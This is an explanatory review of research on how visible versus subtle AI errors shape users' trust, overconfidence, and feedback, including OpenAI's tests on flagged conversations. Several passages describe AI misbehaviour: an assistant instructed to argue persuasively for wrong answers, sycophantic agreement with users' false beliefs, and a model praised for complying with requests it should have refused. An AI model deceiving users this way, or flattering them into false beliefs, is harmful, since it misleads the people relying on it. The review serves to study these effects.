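Participants lowered their estimates for ChatGPT more when it failed easy problems than when it failed hard ones. On average, 9% of people had failed the easy problems and 77% the hard ones. Each additional percentage point in this human failure rate reduced the drop in participants' estimates by an estimated 0.076 points, so the drop was about 5 points larger after an easy failure than after a hard one. When other participants judged a human test-taker, the difference was about 11 points. People therefore expected problems that are hard for humans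 to be hard for ChatGPT too, but they reacted less to its easy failures than to a person's.

A problem's difficulty mattered more after a success than after a failure. Success on a hard problem raised estimates of ChatGPT by about 13 points more than success on an easy one. An impressive answer may therefore distort people's expectations more than an embarrassing mistake does.

Participants always knew whether the answer was wrong, so the penalty for easy failures can't come from participants noticing them more often. That makes this experiment better evidence about the penalty than the one with the automated aid, though the effect was modest.

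### All or nothing

If people think of an AI as simply strong or weak, they may have trouble choosing which tasks to give it. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with an AI that had a 66% success rate on both easy and hard problems. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, so the best plan was to give the AI only the hard ones. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or the AI, and learned after each whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who should do a final set of easy problems and a final set of hard ones.

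For some of the 117 participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. For the others, it was a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best plan was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group.

In an earlier sample of 309 people, all-or-nothing use was also less common with the black box, but people did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, and they labelled the problems more clearly the second time.

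These participants could see that the AI failed a third of the easy problems they gave it, and many still let it do all of them. So a noticed error can reduce trust too little as well as too much. People who judge an AI by one general level of ability may forgive its failures on simple tasks because it is good at difficult ones.

### Foolish answers from a parenting chatbot

An AI can fail an easy task without giving a foolish answer. For example, 3995 and 105 are both wrong answers to the same easy sum, but 3995 looks more reasonable. To find out whether how a mistake looks affects people's trust, researchers have to vary the wrong answer and keep the question the same.

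Dreyfuss and Raux did this with pairs of useless answers from the parenting chatbot Dewey, such as its replies about installing a car seat and about baby food. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a collection that people have checked, so it typically errs by giving a good answer to the wrong question.

The 905 participants were parents or expecting a child. Each read five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three contained useful answers and were the same for everyone. The last two contained useless answers. Half of the participants saw fairly reasonable misunderstandings, and the other half saw unreasonable ones. After each exchange, participants estimated how often Dewey would answer correctly and rated their trust in it. At the end, they chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles.

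| | Reasonable mistakes | Unreasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in estimated accuracy | — | 80% larger |
| Fall in trust | — | 75% larger |
| Chose the link to the chatbot | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The difference in link choices was statistically clear (p = 0.005). The difference in later use is based on only about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other, so its size is very uncertain. Both groups judged the same chatbot, which users mostly find accurate, so their opinions didn't differ because of its quality.

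The experiment was designed to separate how heavily people penalise an error from how likely they are to notice it. Other parents had rated the answers in each pair as about equally useless. If participants saw them the same way, the unreasonable answers lost more trust because participants penalised the chatbot more for them, rather than because they noticed those errors more often.

That condition is less certain to hold here than in the maths experiment, where the researchers marked each answer right or wrong. Parents who rated usefulness were told to read closely because "some answers may appear useful at a glance". The participants who judged Dewey were also told to read carefully, but some may still have accepted advice on installing a car seat as a helpful reply.

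Missed errors might explain part of the difference in lost trust, but probably not all of it. Unreasonable errors reduced estimated accuracy 1.8 times as much as reasonable ones. Suppose everyone noticed the unreasonable errors, everyone who noticed an error lost the same amount of trust, and nobody else lost any. Then 44% of participants would have to have missed the reasonable errors to explain the whole difference. That seems high for answers that other parents typically rated 1 or 2 out of 5 for usefulness.

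The experiment shows that people penalise foolish mistakes more than reasonable ones, but both kinds were fairly easy to notice. Even the reasonable mistakes were answers to a different question from the one asked. Neither group saw a reply that addressed the question but got a fact wrong, such as a well-written reply with the wrong medicine dose.

### The drawing tool

Anthis and colleagues expected to find a similar penalty but mostly didn't. Their 577 participants, a representative sample of US adults, watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw sketches of new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each one, earning $0.50 if it succeeded. The researchers drew a random price for each task, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid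 the price and used the tool. This rule gave participants a reason to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

More errors lowered the bids, as expected:

| Errors in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Value of the chance at the demonstrated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column multiplies the $0.50 reward by the share of demonstrations that succeeded. By that standard, the tool's value fell by 20 cents from the first row to the last, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may reasonably have expected results different from the demonstrations. Still, the small fall in bids doesn't suggest that they were quick to abandon a tool that made mistakes. The study had no group that saw a perfect tool, so it can't show how much the first error lowers bids.

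People bid an average of $0.23 after seeing errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after seeing errors on hard ones. The estimated difference, about a cent before rounding, was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). But people who saw errors on easy diagrams did become significantly less positive about how useful AI is in general (p = 0.036). In an analysis not planned in advance, people bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, but only among those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI.

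### Why did the experiments disagree?

The drawing experiment may have been too small to detect a realistic penalty. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect a difference of about 5 cents, but going from one error to five lowered bids by only 6 cents. The result rules out a very large penalty, but the estimate is imprecise enough to allow a moderate one of 2 or 3 cents, about as much as two additional errors would lower bids.

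The experiments also gave people different evidence. In the drawing experiment, everyone saw the same ten tasks, so a tool that failed on the simple diagrams had also succeeded on the complex ones. In the ability model, those successes make up for the failures. With the invented strong and weak AIs, a user who sees an easy failure and a hard success compares 0.04 × 0.60 for the strong AI with 0.20 × 0.20 for the weak one, and puts the chance that the AI is strong at 37.5%. A user who sees an easy success and a hard failure compares 0.96 × 0.40 with 0.80 × 0.80 and gets the same 37.5%.

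The two answers match because the example follows the Rasch model, a standard model of school tests. In that model, when everyone takes the same test, knowing which answers were right adds no information about ability beyond the number right. People who reason this way would not penalise easy errors in the drawing experiment. They would penalise them in the maths experiment, where they saw a single answer, and in the chatbot experiment, where both groups saw the same good answers and only the mistakes differed. The results may therefore conflict less than they seem to. This reasoning can't explain everything, because people whose automated aid missed easy targets did trust it less, although they may also have noticed more of its misses.

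Anthis and colleagues suggest instead that people's reactions depend on how well they understand where a tool fails, as well as on whether it fails where they expected. Participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and then a summary of the results, so they could learn the pattern whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks. People rely on calculators, which can do long division but can't hold a conversation, because they know what to expect from them. If this is right, errors on easy tasks should damage trust more when they seem random. The researchers propose testing this with errors whose pattern is harder to learn.

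Familiarity might matter for the same reason. Someone who has often read that AI fails at simple things will be less surprised to see it happen, and should lose less trust. The unplanned analysis of people who rarely encounter AI content is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because people who follow AI news differ from others in many ways.

Finally, the drawing experiment varied the task, and a botched three-box diagram may not look much more foolish than a botched seven-box one. The chatbot experiment varied the answer itself, and baby food is a strange reply to a question about car seats. Of these experiments, only the chatbot one tested whether a mistake's appearance affects trust, and it found a clear effect. Its participants saw only two mistakes each, so it can't show whether the extra loss of trust lasts once people have used a system for months.

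When people have to find errors themselves, the average trust lost per error is the chance that they notice it multiplied by the trust they lose when they do. Suppose users notice 95% of glaring errors and 60% of plausible ones, as in the earlier invented example, and each glaring error they notice reduces trust 1.8 times as much as a plausible one. The average glaring error then reduces trust by 0.95 × 1.8, or 1.71 units, and the average plausible error by 0.60. The glaring error damages the system's reputation nearly three times as much, even if both harm the user equally.

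## Do visible failures give people false confidence about subtle ones?

Seeing and catching an AI's obvious mistakes might mislead people in three ways. They might judge how often it is wrong by the errors they notice, so that a model with few glaring errors seems to make few errors of any kind. They might overrate their ability to catch the errors that remain. And when some errors are marked, they might assume that everything unmarked is correct. There is fairly good evidence that people judge an AI by the errors they notice. The other two ideas rest mostly on studies of related problems. Several studies suggest that noticing an error makes people warier instead.

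### Counting only the errors people notice

Suppose 4% of a model's answers contain a glaring error and another 8% contain a plausible one. Users notice 90% of the glaring errors and 20% of the plausible ones. The model is wrong 12% of the time, but users notice errors in only 5.2% of its answers (0.9 × 4 + 0.2 × 8). The table compares two updates that would each cut the true error rate to 8%. All the numbers are invented.

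| Share of answers | Before | Update that mostly fixes glaring errors | Update that fixes only plausible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaring errors | 4% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Plausible errors | 8% | 7.5% | 4% |
| All errors | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Errors users notice | 5.2% | 1.95% | 4.4% |
| Errors users miss | 6.8% | 6.05% | 3.6% |

Fixing mostly glaring errors would reduce total errors by a third but noticed errors by 62.5%, so users would think the model had improved much more than it had. The errors they miss would fall by only 11%. Fixing plausible errors would nearly halve the number users miss, but they would notice only 15% fewer errors and might think little had changed.

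Even a careful user would have trouble correcting for this. Suppose someone once checked every answer and learned that they notice 43% of the errors (5.2 ÷ 12). After the update that mostly fixes glaring errors, they notice errors in 1.95% of answers and estimate that the model is wrong 4.5% of the time (1.95 ÷ 0.43). The true figure is 8%, and their estimate is too low because they now notice only 24% of the errors.

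### An assistant that was always wrong

These numbers matter only if people judge a model by the errors they notice. The best evidence comes from four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants first answered 30 hard two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. In the first two experiments, they got about half right, no better than guessing.

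They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant in a text chat and answered again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants ended up agreeing with it.

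| Experiment | Adviser | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | — | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | — | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | — | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | — | 16% |
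| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | — |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | — |

In the first experiment, a reliable source told 123 students the correct answer after each conversation. They relied less on an assistant with a bad record, but after it had been wrong four times in a row, 61% still adopted its answer to the fifth question, which they had been very unsure about. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the assistant's record made no difference to how much they relied on it.

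The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. It also made the assistant's task harder by using, as the fifth question, the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant always had to argue for a wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students followed an assistant that had always been right and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). One-line hints that only named an answer persuaded fewer students, but students again adjusted to the source's record only when they had feedback.

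The fourth experiment used adults recruited online, who all received feedback. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, participants who disagreed with GPT-5 adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. After a perfect record over four questions, the rate for GPT-5 was 90%, which was not a statistically significant increase. People apparently trusted the AI highly from the start, and feedback mattered mostly because it could lower that trust.

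Participants also rated how often the assistant had said wrong things, on a scale from 1 to 7. With feedback, the average ratings were 3.0 for the assistant that was always right, 4.6 for the one that was right half the time and 5.6 for the one that was always wrong. Without feedback, they were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0. Participants without feedback noticed that something was wrong, but they couldn't tell an assistant that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong. We would expect this if people count the errors they notice and make little allowance for the ones they miss.

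People who resisted false claims didn't come to distrust the assistant that made them. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, students who disagreed with the assistant adopted its answer 83% of the time when it was always right and 53% when it was always wrong. By the fifth conversation, both groups followed it equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but wouldn't conclude that the assistant was unreliable unless someone confirmed it.

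These experiments made it hard for participants to judge the assistant without feedback. The model was set up to persuade, whereas chatbots usually make mistakes by accident and may withdraw an answer when challenged. Someone who knows a subject well would also normally find that a bad assistant contradicts them more often than a good one does. The design removed this clue by having the assistant in every group agree with the participant on two of the first four questions and disagree on the other two. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations, so the results may not apply to someone who has used a chatbot at work for months.

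The experiments also didn't compare glaring errors with plausible ones. They show that people can keep trusting an assistant even when they resist some of its false claims, but they don't show that seeing obvious errors raises that trust.

### Gell-Mann amnesia

The novelist Michael Crichton described a similar lapse in people who read the news. They see the mistakes in a report on a subject they know well, then trust the same outlet's reports on other subjects. Crichton named this *Gell-Mann amnesia* after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Nielsen's *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia* applies the idea to AI.

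No experiment seems to test this directly with AI. The second experiment by Jones and colleagues comes close. Students often resisted the always-wrong assistant on questions where they were 93% confident on average, then followed it on a question where they were only 23% confident. But "amnesia" implies that people recognise a mistake and then disregard it. These students may never have decided that the assistant was wrong, and those who received confirmation did become more cautious.

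Other research suggests that people do carry their opinion of an AI from one part of a task to another. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, cite a 2024 study by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves that found this when people could judge only some stages of a task. This could protect people if they see errors in the part they understand, but mislead them if that part happens to be the one the AI does well.

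An AI's accuracy varies by subject, so trusting it more in some subjects than in others can be reasonable. But people who find errors only in their own field may be unable to recognise them in others.

### Do people overrate their own checking?

In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar subjects. One said they sometimes recognized a wrong answer because it was a "weird way to say it", a test that would miss a plausible error.

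Experiments led by Aalto University in Finland may offer evidence of this overconfidence. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used GPT-4o to answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. They had to prompt it at least once per question. On average, they got 13.0 questions right but thought they had got 16.5 right.

In a second study, the researchers promised a bonus for accurate guesses and added a group that worked without AI:

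| | Questions right, out of 20 | Participants' own guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245 people with GPT-4o | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| 207 people without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by about the same amount, so this comparison gives no sign that using AI made people more overconfident. In the first study, the researchers did find a larger bias with AI, using a statistical model to compare participants with an earlier sample of people who had worked without it. But the earlier sample had taken the test for a different study.

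The studies also don't show that people overrated their ability to catch ChatGPT's mistakes. The researchers didn't ask participants how many mistakes they thought they had caught, and didn't separate glaring errors from plausible ones. After the task in the first study, participants guessed on average that ChatGPT would have got 17.7 questions right by itself, more than the 16.5 they guessed for their own work with its help. People who thought they were correcting many of its errors should have expected to beat it. They seem instead to have overrated ChatGPT, which averaged 13.7 on its own.

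The guesses about ChatGPT's score vary more than is possible on a 20-question test, so some participants must have entered numbers above 20. But the researchers sorted participants into four groups by score, and the guesses in two of those groups show no sign of this problem. People in these two groups expected about the same score from ChatGPT alone as from themselves with its help (17.7 compared with 17.4 in one group, and 18.0 compared with 17.7 in the other).

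Many participants did little checking, so they had little chance to catch mistakes. In the first study, 59% said they relied heavily on ChatGPT, for example by pasting in each question and accepting the answer, while 22% used it to check answers they had worked out themselves. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account from the Helsinki computing institute HIIT, reports that most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per question.

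The experiments provide more evidence about how people judge the AI. Participants thought ChatGPT reasoned better than 70% of other AI systems before the task, and better than 76% afterwards. By itself, ChatGPT got nearly a third of the questions wrong, but the researchers didn't tell participants which ones. Using it without that feedback seems to have improved their opinion of it.

Participants had some awareness of their mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 in right answers and 77 in wrong ones. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) mentions the "illusion of explanatory depth" as a possible cause of the overconfidence. Fluent explanations may make people feel they understand something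 better than they do.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that AI can make people less aware of what they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes how researchers gave people access to a model that was usually wrong on the questions they had to answer. People working alone admitted not knowing the answer 44% of the time and got 27% right. Those with the AI admitted it 3% of the time and got 9% right. Paying people for good performance raised the AI group's figures only to 8% and 16%. But these people had accepted wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show that catching obvious errors makes anyone overconfident.

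Feeling knowledgeable may not protect people either. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were more confident and somewhat more accurate at first, but the assistant persuaded them just as easily. None of these studies measured whether people grew more confident in their checking after catching an obvious error.

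### Does marking some errors make the rest look sound?

Research on false news suggests that warnings about some items can make the others more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, these participants rated false headlines with a warning 0.187 on average. They rated false headlines without a warning 0.229, slightly higher than the 0.220 average among participants who saw no warnings.

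The effect was larger in a second study, which asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. They said they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the false headlines without a stamp, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in a group that saw no stamps.

Pennycook and colleagues explain this as a reasonable inference. If fact-checkers stamp the false headlines they find, a headline without a stamp is more likely to be true. In the second study, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true for participants who saw the "FALSE" stamps, which raised the chance that an unstamped headline was true from 50% to 80%. The same inference made the unstamped false headlines seem more likely to be true. When the researchers also stamped many of the true headlines "TRUE", the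 effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because people could see that fact-checkers hadn't yet checked the unstamped ones.

The warnings still did more good than harm. Each participant saw 16 false headlines and would have shared about 4.8 of them when none carried a stamp, but only 3.4 when 12 did. If the effects per headline stayed the same, stamping more than about a third of the false headlines would reduce how many of them were shared overall.

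Something similar might happen when software highlights doubtful passages in an AI's answer, or when a colleague corrects part of a draft. But the analogy is imperfect, because the headlines came from many sources, so a warning on one was little evidence about the others. The errors in an AI's answer all come from the same model, so finding one is evidence that there may be more.

Suppose a draft is equally likely to come from a careful model that makes two errors on average or a sloppy one that makes six, and the errors are scattered at random. Before reading, someone who catches half of all errors should expect to miss two. If the reader catches three errors, the chance that the model is sloppy rises to about 79%, and the reader should expect to have missed 2.6. If the reader catches none, the expected number missed falls to 1.2. A reader who feels reassured after finding three errors should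 instead be less confident in the rest of the draft.

In a related problem called *satisfaction of search*, radiologists who find one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss a second. They may stop looking because they are satisfied with what they have found, as the name suggests, but the first abnormality may also take up their attention or lead them to look for more of the same kind. Someone who finds an invented quotation in an AI's report might likewise check all the other quotations and overlook a wrong number. This is also an analogy, and the person wouldn't necessarily have false confidence, because they could miss the number while still suspecting that the report contained more errors.

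### Does a noticed error make people warier?

The opposing view is that noticing any error makes people warier of everything the system produces, so glaring errors might help them catch plausible ones. Research on algorithm aversion supports the first claim.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 31% of participants said that their experiences with false AI content had significantly reduced their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease, and 49% reported no change. One participant, reacting to an example, wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Yet only two participants reported using language models less as a result.

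Even a corrected error can reduce trust. Kim and colleagues had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI assistant corrected the mistake before the schedule was final. Participants still trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again. This counts against the idea that people feel reassured once someone catches an error. But the human adviser made the mistake, not the AI, and participants didn't have to find it themselves.

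*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. Participants estimated probabilities in a series of tasks with images and could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's recommendation. The researchers looked for cases where participants probably thought the AI had made an obvious mistake. They defined these as cases where participants were at least 90% sure, the AI disagreed, and they barely changed their estimate, despite having revised at least one earlier estimate.

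On the next task, participants moved 0.7 percentage points less towards the AI's recommendation, after adjustment for other differences (p = 0.021). Two other measures also fell slightly, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Any added caution was very small. The researchers identified the AI's "mistakes" by participants' reactions, so the AI may have been right in some of these cases.

General caution about AI may not protect people from particular errors. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which a warning reduced people's trust in AI as a source of information but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims on their reasoning. Warier people would still have to check answers to get better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The programmers who fixed more hidden defects right after a visible failure may have done this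 kind of checking.

Glaring errors might still help people judge a source when nobody tells them the right answers. Jones and colleagues discuss a study from 2000 in which people guessed the years of historical events and learned to rely less on poor human advisers, even without feedback. This is possibly because some bad advice is obviously wrong, and an adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 clearly knows little about it. In the AI experiments, by contrast, wrong answers came with persuasive arguments, and people without feedback didn't learn to discount them.

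If this explanation is right, people are more likely to become overconfident when a model stops making glaring errors than when they see such errors. As in the hypothetical update, they would lose a warning sign while most of the plausible errors remained.

### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment seems to have tested whether glaring errors change how well people catch the same plausible errors in a chatbot's answers. Researchers could do this by giving three groups 40 answers each from what appears to be the same assistant:

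| Group | Correct answers | Glaring errors | Plausible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Glaring errors added | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Plausible errors added | 28 | 0 | 12 |

Everyone would then judge the same 20 new answers, six of them wrong but plausible, and could look things up. If glaring errors make people warier, the group that saw them should look up more answers and catch more of the six errors than the group that saw few errors. If glaring errors create false confidence, the group that saw them should catch fewer. The researchers would also have to count how many correct answers people rejected.

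The same experiment could test how accurate people think the assistant is and how well they think they check its answers. The two groups with added errors would each have seen 12 wrong answers, so if people judge the assistant by the errors they notice, the group that saw only plausible errors should rate it as more accurate than the other group does. Everyone could also estimate what share of the errors in the last 20 answers they caught. If catching obvious mistakes makes people overrate their checking, the group that saw glaring errors should overestimate this share the most.

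To test the effect of marking errors, a fourth group could see the same first 40 answers as the few-errors group, then judge the final 20 with three of the six errors highlighted. If highlighting makes the rest look sound, this group should catch fewer of the other three errors than the few-errors group does. Half of the people in every group should receive ground-truth feedback on the first 40 answers, because such feedback made a large difference in the experiments with the persuasive assistant.

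If people normally catch 30% of plausible errors, a study would need about 1,370 judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%. If each person judges six errors, that is about 230 people per group, or somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. The fourth group would need twice as many people because each would judge only three unmarked errors. The experiment would need at least 1,150 participants in total, and more to measure the effect of feedback within each group.

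## What do users' ratings and complaints record about errors?

Developers learn about an error from users only if somebody notices it, minds it and reacts in a way the developer can see. Each step filters out some errors. Lay readers missed many of GPT-3.5's fabrications even in an experiment that asked them about accuracy. People also don't mind every error they notice. About half of the British doctors surveyed about AI scribes considered the errors they found insignificant or minor.

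Even people who mind an error often don't react to it. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019. Annotators found 48 errors by the chatbot but only 11 replies in which users showed that something was wrong. Even if each reply concerned a different error, users did not respond to 77% of the errors. Some users may not have noticed the errors, and people had little reason to correct such a primitive chatbot.

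When users do react, developers can see it in several ways, none of which points only to errors:

| What the user does | What it might mean apart from a factual error |
|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs down | The answer was slow, rude, unhelpful or true but unwelcome |
| Flags an answer as false | The user is mistaken |
| Votes for one of two answers | The other answer was less pleasant to read |
| Rephrases the request | The first request was unclear |
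| Leaves | The user got what they wanted |

### Few people click

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an AI coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs up or down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. If one answer in ten was wrong, there were about 3,600 wrong answers, and the developers flagged fewer than 6% of them even if all 200 clicks were complaints about wrong answers.

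Users also rarely rate the output of Asta, a research tool from the Allen Institute for AI that finds papers and answers scientific questions. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found that users rated fewer than 2% of its reports. Clicking through to a paper was a better predictor of whether users came back, so the researchers used those clicks as their main measure of success. But someone might open a paper because the AI's summary looks useful or because it looks wrong.

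The people who rate conversations aren't a random sample of users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, warns that users may be more likely to rate conversations that went notably well or badly. A conversation with an unnoticed error may seem ordinary, so users probably leave it unrated, or give it a thumbs up if the answer was impressive.

### Complaints within the conversation

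Users also say what they think of an answer in their next message. Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 223 conversations from a site where people try out different models, and found feedback in 77 of them. There were 101 pieces of feedback in all:

- 37 repeated or rephrased the request
- 24 asked for clarification
- 18 said the model was wrong and gave some correction
- 13 said only that it was wrong
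- 9 were praise

So fewer than a third of these messages told the model it was wrong. The researchers left out cases where a user ignores an error and carries on, because recognising those cases requires finding the error first.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found feedback far more often. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, they annotated 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chats with GPT models, and counted the user's second message as feedback in 30 of them. Their definition is broad enough to include a user asking the model to label an axis on a plot, which suggests that the plot was incomplete but not that anything in it was false. A high rate of feedback therefore doesn't mean that users catch many errors.

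Developers need software to find feedback in millions of conversations, and the software's errors add more noise. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out weren't feedback. Newer models may do better, but ambiguous messages would still require guesswork.

Praise is an unreliable sign of quality too. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

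Nam and colleagues tried measuring developers' reactions by the tone of their next message instead of by ratings. An AI model classed about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive, which yielded about 13 times as many reactions as the thumbs ratings. But a third of the conversations contained only one request, so they had no next message to analyse. Those developers may have received a correct answer, believed a wrong one or given up. The researchers also warn that a user may be "satisfied with a plausible but subtly incorrect" answer.

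### OpenAI's tests of flagged conversations

OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, after removing identifying details. When it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's on this test, and that its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

The error rate per claim and the error rate per response can differ a lot because a longer response has more chances to contain an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response. For example, if a model makes ten claims per response and each has a 5% chance of being false, about 40% of its responses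 contain an error. If the chance falls to 3.85% but the model makes 13 claims, about 40% of its responses still contain an error, so a user who relies on the whole response is no safer.

These tests show whether a new model does better in situations where an older one failed a user, and they can reveal that a problem has come back. They don't show how often the model is wrong in ordinary use, since OpenAI chose the conversations because they had gone wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says error rates on these tests should be much higher than in everyday use.

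The tests can also catch errors that users didn't notice. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI had an AI grader with web access look for any factual error in the new responses, so it could find plausible errors that the original user would have missed. But the tests include a conversation only if the user noticed at least one error, so they leave out any subject in which users can't recognise any of the errors.

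A test made up of an older model's mistakes can also exaggerate a newer model's improvement. Suppose two models each get about 10% of questions wrong, but different ones. If users flag only the first model's errors, a test built from those errors will make the second model look much better, although the two are equally accurate. OpenAI's comparisons have the same bias to the extent that the flagged errors came from the older model being compared.

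The bias should be strongest when OpenAI counts how often a model repeats the exact error a user flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer factual errors overall. Perhaps OpenAI had fixed the errors users complained about, or Sol just made different ones. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on both measures, with "substantially fewer" errors than Sol.

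If most complaints are about glaring errors, an update that mainly fixes those will reduce flagged errors by a larger percentage than errors overall. The update will also seem to users like a bigger improvement than it is.

The published results don't show that OpenAI's models improved more on flagged conversations than on other prompts, as we would expect if they had improved mainly on the errors users complain about. The table compares the reduction in errors on flagged conversations with the reduction on difficult prompts about high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The figures come from VentureBeat for GPT-5.3 Instant, from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), and from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) for the last two models.

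| New model | Compared with | Flagged conversations | High-stakes prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, with web search | Its predecessor | 22.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 30% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% | About 60% |

The models improved at least as much on the high-stakes prompts. The two sets differ in difficulty and subject, so the gaps between the columns are hard to interpret. But the high-stakes prompts are a useful check on the flagged conversations because OpenAI didn't select them by whether a user had noticed an error.

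### What do raters reward?

Ratings also depend on how an answer sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to score the overall quality of AI answers and other crowdworkers to mark specific kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then had models write more and less assertive answers. Compared with experts, the crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers.

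So asking people to look for errors doesn't fully solve the problem. Raters may score a wrong answer highly because they care more about other qualities than accuracy, but they may also have missed the error because the answer was worded confidently.

People also reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that in an existing set of human preferences, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. In a separate experiment, they showed crowdworkers a user's false belief, along with replies that convincingly agreed with it and replies that corrected it. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They were judging replies to somebody else, so flattery can't easily explain their mistakes, and they probably couldn't tell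 which reply was true.

*Who's in Charge?* looked at real users' conversations in which Claude might have distorted their beliefs, values or actions, for example by agreeing that other people were persecuting them. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than other conversations. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice, but users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversations favourably. We would expect this if people complain about harm they recognise. However, an AI model classified the conversations, and it could only infer from the text what users believed or did.

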